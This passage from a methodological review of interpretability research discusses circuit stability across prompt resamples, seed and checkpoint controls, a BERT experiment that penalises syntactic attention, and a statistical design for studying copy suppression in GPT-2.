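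Changing the search settings had larger effects. For the Greater-Than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one setting gave a circuit of 28 edges and another a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet they disagreed with the full model at similar rates, on 19 and 20 per cent of prompts.

If resampling the prompts at a single checkpoint gives an overlap of 0.56, the same overlap between two checkpoints is not evidence that the circuit changed. Tigges and colleagues saw circuits fluctuate during training, especially in the smallest Pythia models. They used a related search method, with 70 prompts for IOI, so some of the fluctuation may have come from the search. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

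Better estimates can reduce some of this variation. When Wu and colleagues resampled the prompts, the circuits found with their new scoring method overlapped at least as much as those found with the usual one. But more data can't help if several circuits explain the behaviour equally well. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes earlier research on networks small enough to check every candidate circuit, where several reproduced the same behaviour.

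A low overlap also doesn't show that two circuits work differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task. They used tokens that were common in the training data to extract some circuits and rare tokens to extract others. The circuits had different edges, but the edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

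The test could also detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six models, direct ablations showed that the two rules used different components, and the test found circuits that differed in function as well as structure.

They also found that a common way of testing circuits can overstate their accuracy. Suppose a circuit includes the connection from head A to head B. Many tests leave all of A's outgoing connections intact, including those the search excluded. In the Pythia models, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

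However, circuits with different edges are not always interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found that its circuits differed in function too. A researcher who finds different circuits in two conditions should therefore test each circuit on the other condition's prompts before concluding that the mechanism changed.

### Controls for heads and checkpoints

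Testing a model with random weights shows how high a score can get without training. For ablations, Xu compares removing the chosen heads with removing random heads from the same layers, and with removing every head in those layers, which gives an upper limit for the effect. If removing four chosen heads lowers accuracy by 20 points and removing all 32 heads in their layers lowers it by 22, the four account for most of the effect.

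Tracing heads backward from the final checkpoint misses those that had the function and lost it, so the researcher should also score every head at every checkpoint. A model with 144 heads and 154 checkpoints produces 22,176 scores, so a few will probably pass a threshold by chance. Requiring a head to pass at two neighbouring checkpoints, on different prompts, would remove most of these false positives.

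Neither search shows that a head caused the model to improve. Moving the head's fully trained weights into an earlier checkpoint, as Dahiya and Blondin did, comes closer to showing this.

### Repeating the measurement over seeds

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, made it much cheaper to study several seeds. They trained nine more versions of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and released 154 checkpoints for each run. Together with the original models, this gives ten seeds per size. Most of the new runs changed the starting weights and the training data order together. Researchers can use the extra 160M runs, which changed only one of the two, to find out which determines the heads that take on a function.

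The data seed determines both the order of the text and which documents appear together in a sequence, because the training software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences. This could matter for copying, since a model can copy a word from an unrelated document in the same sequence.

Accuracy and the timing of learning were mostly consistent across seeds, but the models often gave different answers to individual questions. At the end of training, Cohen's kappa between them was about 0.5 on two multiple-choice tests, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

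At 410 million parameters, two of the ten runs had sudden loss spikes and finished with unusually low accuracy. Three runs drawn at random from these ten would include at least one of the two 53 per cent of the time. A researcher should therefore set a rule in advance for excluding failed runs, based on the loss alone, so that nobody can drop a run because its heads gave an unwelcome result.

Extra checkpoints can't replace extra seeds. If a head becomes unusually strong by chance at step 20,000 and stays that way, all 123 later checkpoints will reflect the same chance event. Ten runs with 154 checkpoints each provide only ten independent observations. One way to account for this is to reduce each run to a single number, such as the step at which the motif first reaches half its final strength.

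### Comparing model families and measuring ordinary loss

Few public models differ in only one respect. One useful pair is the two versions of Pythia, which EleutherAI trained on the Pile with and without duplicate documents. Comparing them can show the effect of repeating whole documents in training, but the pair is less suitable for studying copy suppression, because removing duplicate documents does little to change how often a word repeats within a document.

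GPT-2, Pythia and OLMo share a design and were trained mostly on English text, which limits what a researcher can conclude from finding a motif in all three. Models outside this group help more. van der Wal and colleagues note that Pythia's main learning phases resemble those of BERT-style models and recurrent networks, so features found only in GPT-style transformers can't be the cause of these phases.

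The loss on ordinary text shows whether a motif helps with what the model was trained to do, but the effect can be as small as the 0.010 nats for L10H7. Suppose the change in loss from removing a head has a standard deviation of 0.3 nats across tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the standard error is 0.0095, about as large as the effect. With a million tokens, it is 0.0003. These figures assume that tokens are independent, but tokens from the same document are related, so the researcher should calculate the error by resampling whole documents.

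### Blocking a head type during training

The best model for a blocking experiment comes from BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of BERT's heads specialise in grammatical relations, for example by attending from a verb to its object. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tested whether the model needs this syntactic attention by adding a term to the training loss:

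loss = ordinary loss + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The sum covers pairs of grammatically connected words, and γ is the highest attention weight between the words in each pair. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention, and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. BLiMP tests whether the model prefers the grammatical sentence in each pair, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

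| Syntactic attention | Ordinary loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training worsened both the model's grammar and its general predictions. This counts against the idea that the attention pattern is a by-product, because blocking a by-product shouldn't make the loss worse. Suppressing it only briefly left grammar about the same and slightly improved the loss, though the improvement was no longer significant after longer training. Promoting it throughout training made the loss much worse, so more of a useful structure isn't necessarily better.

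The timing of the block had a large effect. In normal training, syntactic attention increased abruptly, and BLiMP accuracy began to rise soon afterwards. With syntactic attention suppressed, the loss fell sharply at around step 6,000, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the model learning a different strategy. When they lifted the penalty before this drop, syntactic attention developed sooner and more strongly. When they lifted it well afterwards, the usual abrupt increase did not occur. The models performed worst when the penalty ended during the drop. An experiment that blocks a motif for only one period could therefore make it look either dispensable or essential, depending on the period chosen.

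Chen and colleagues found no correlation across seeds between how much syntactic attention a model had and how well it performed, so comparing ordinary runs would have missed the importance of this kind of attention. But the intervention penalises strong attention between grammatically related words in any head, so the model may have needed to move information between those words without needing specialised heads to do it. A useful control would apply an equal penalty to random pairs of words the same distance apart.

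### A worked design for copy suppression

The same kind of retraining could test why copy suppression forms. A researcher could train GPT-2 Small with tied or untied embeddings, on text with ordinary or reduced repetition. Using five seeds for each of the four combinations would take 20 training runs.

The loss that Şahin and colleagues used to remove the reward for copying would not suit this experiment. It leaves out only repeated pairs of tokens, but copy suppression often concerns a single repeated word, such as "Adobe". Training with it also made their model much worse at predicting text, with a validation loss of 3.76 after 5,000 steps, compared with 2.70 for the control model, which had random tokens left out of the loss. If that model had little copy suppression, the reason might be that it was worse overall.

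Changing the text itself would be cleaner, though such experiments seem to be rare. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that earlier studies of induction mostly used artificial tasks or changed the objective or architecture. To change the text, the researcher could replace names and other content words with random words of the same kind. Every "Adobe" in a document would become the same word, such as "Siemens", in the ordinary-repetition text, while each "Adobe" would get its own random replacement in the reduced-repetition text.

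Both texts are then equally artificial and use the same words about equally often. The random draws must include words already in the document. Otherwise, an earlier word would be less likely than usual to appear again, and training on the text would reward suppression directly.

The same test should be run on all 20 models, using unaltered text. The researcher can add a prediction halfway through the network and measure how much later heads suppress it. Counting how often heads suppress a copied word would be unfair, because a model that never learned to copy has little to suppress. Suppose the researcher raises the logit of a word from the context by 4, and all later heads together lower it by 1.5. For a word that is not in the context, they lower it by 0.3. The copy suppression score is the difference, 1.2.

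| Explanation | Tied, ordinary repetition | Tied, reduced repetition | Untied, ordinary repetition | Untied, reduced repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects naive copying | High | Low | High | Low |
| Cancels the self-copying of tied embeddings | High | High | Low | Low |
| Forced by the architecture, tied or not | High | High | High | High |

The overconfidence explanation predicts that suppression will develop most in the runs that were most overconfident just before the heads formed. It doesn't predict a fixed pattern, because both tying and repetition could affect how confident a model is. The researcher would need frequent early checkpoints to test this explanation.

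A mixed result is likely, because copy suppression also occurs in Pythia's untied models. Suppose the average scores, in the order of the table, are 1.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2. Ordinary repetition then raises the score by 0.9 in tied models and by 0.4 in untied ones. The interaction is the difference between these two increases, 0.5.

A permutation test shows why three seeds per group are too few. To compare two groups of three, the researcher lists all 6! / (3! × 3!) = 20 ways of dividing the six scores into two sets of three and counts how many give a difference at least as large as the real one. If every tied model scores higher than every untied one, only the real division gives a difference that large, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20 = 0.05, the lowest possible value however large the difference is.

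| Seeds per group | Ways to divide the scores | Lowest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 |

With five seeds per group, several comparisons can also reach significance after correction. For three two-sided tests, a Bonferroni correction requires each p-value to be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The lowest possible p-value is 0.029 with four seeds per group and 0.008 with five.

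The interaction needs a different test. The researcher can use the same five data orders in all four groups and calculate the interaction for each order. If there is no real interaction and chance differences are equally likely in either direction, the probability that all five are positive is 1/32, or about 0.03. With three data orders, it would be 1/8.

Untying the embeddings also adds a second matrix of 50,257 × 768 parameters, which increases the total from about 124 million to 163 million, so the untied models might learn faster for reasons unrelated to self-copying. Comparing the tied and untied models at the same loss, as well as after the same number of tokens, would show whether a difference in copy suppression reflects only how far each model has progressed.
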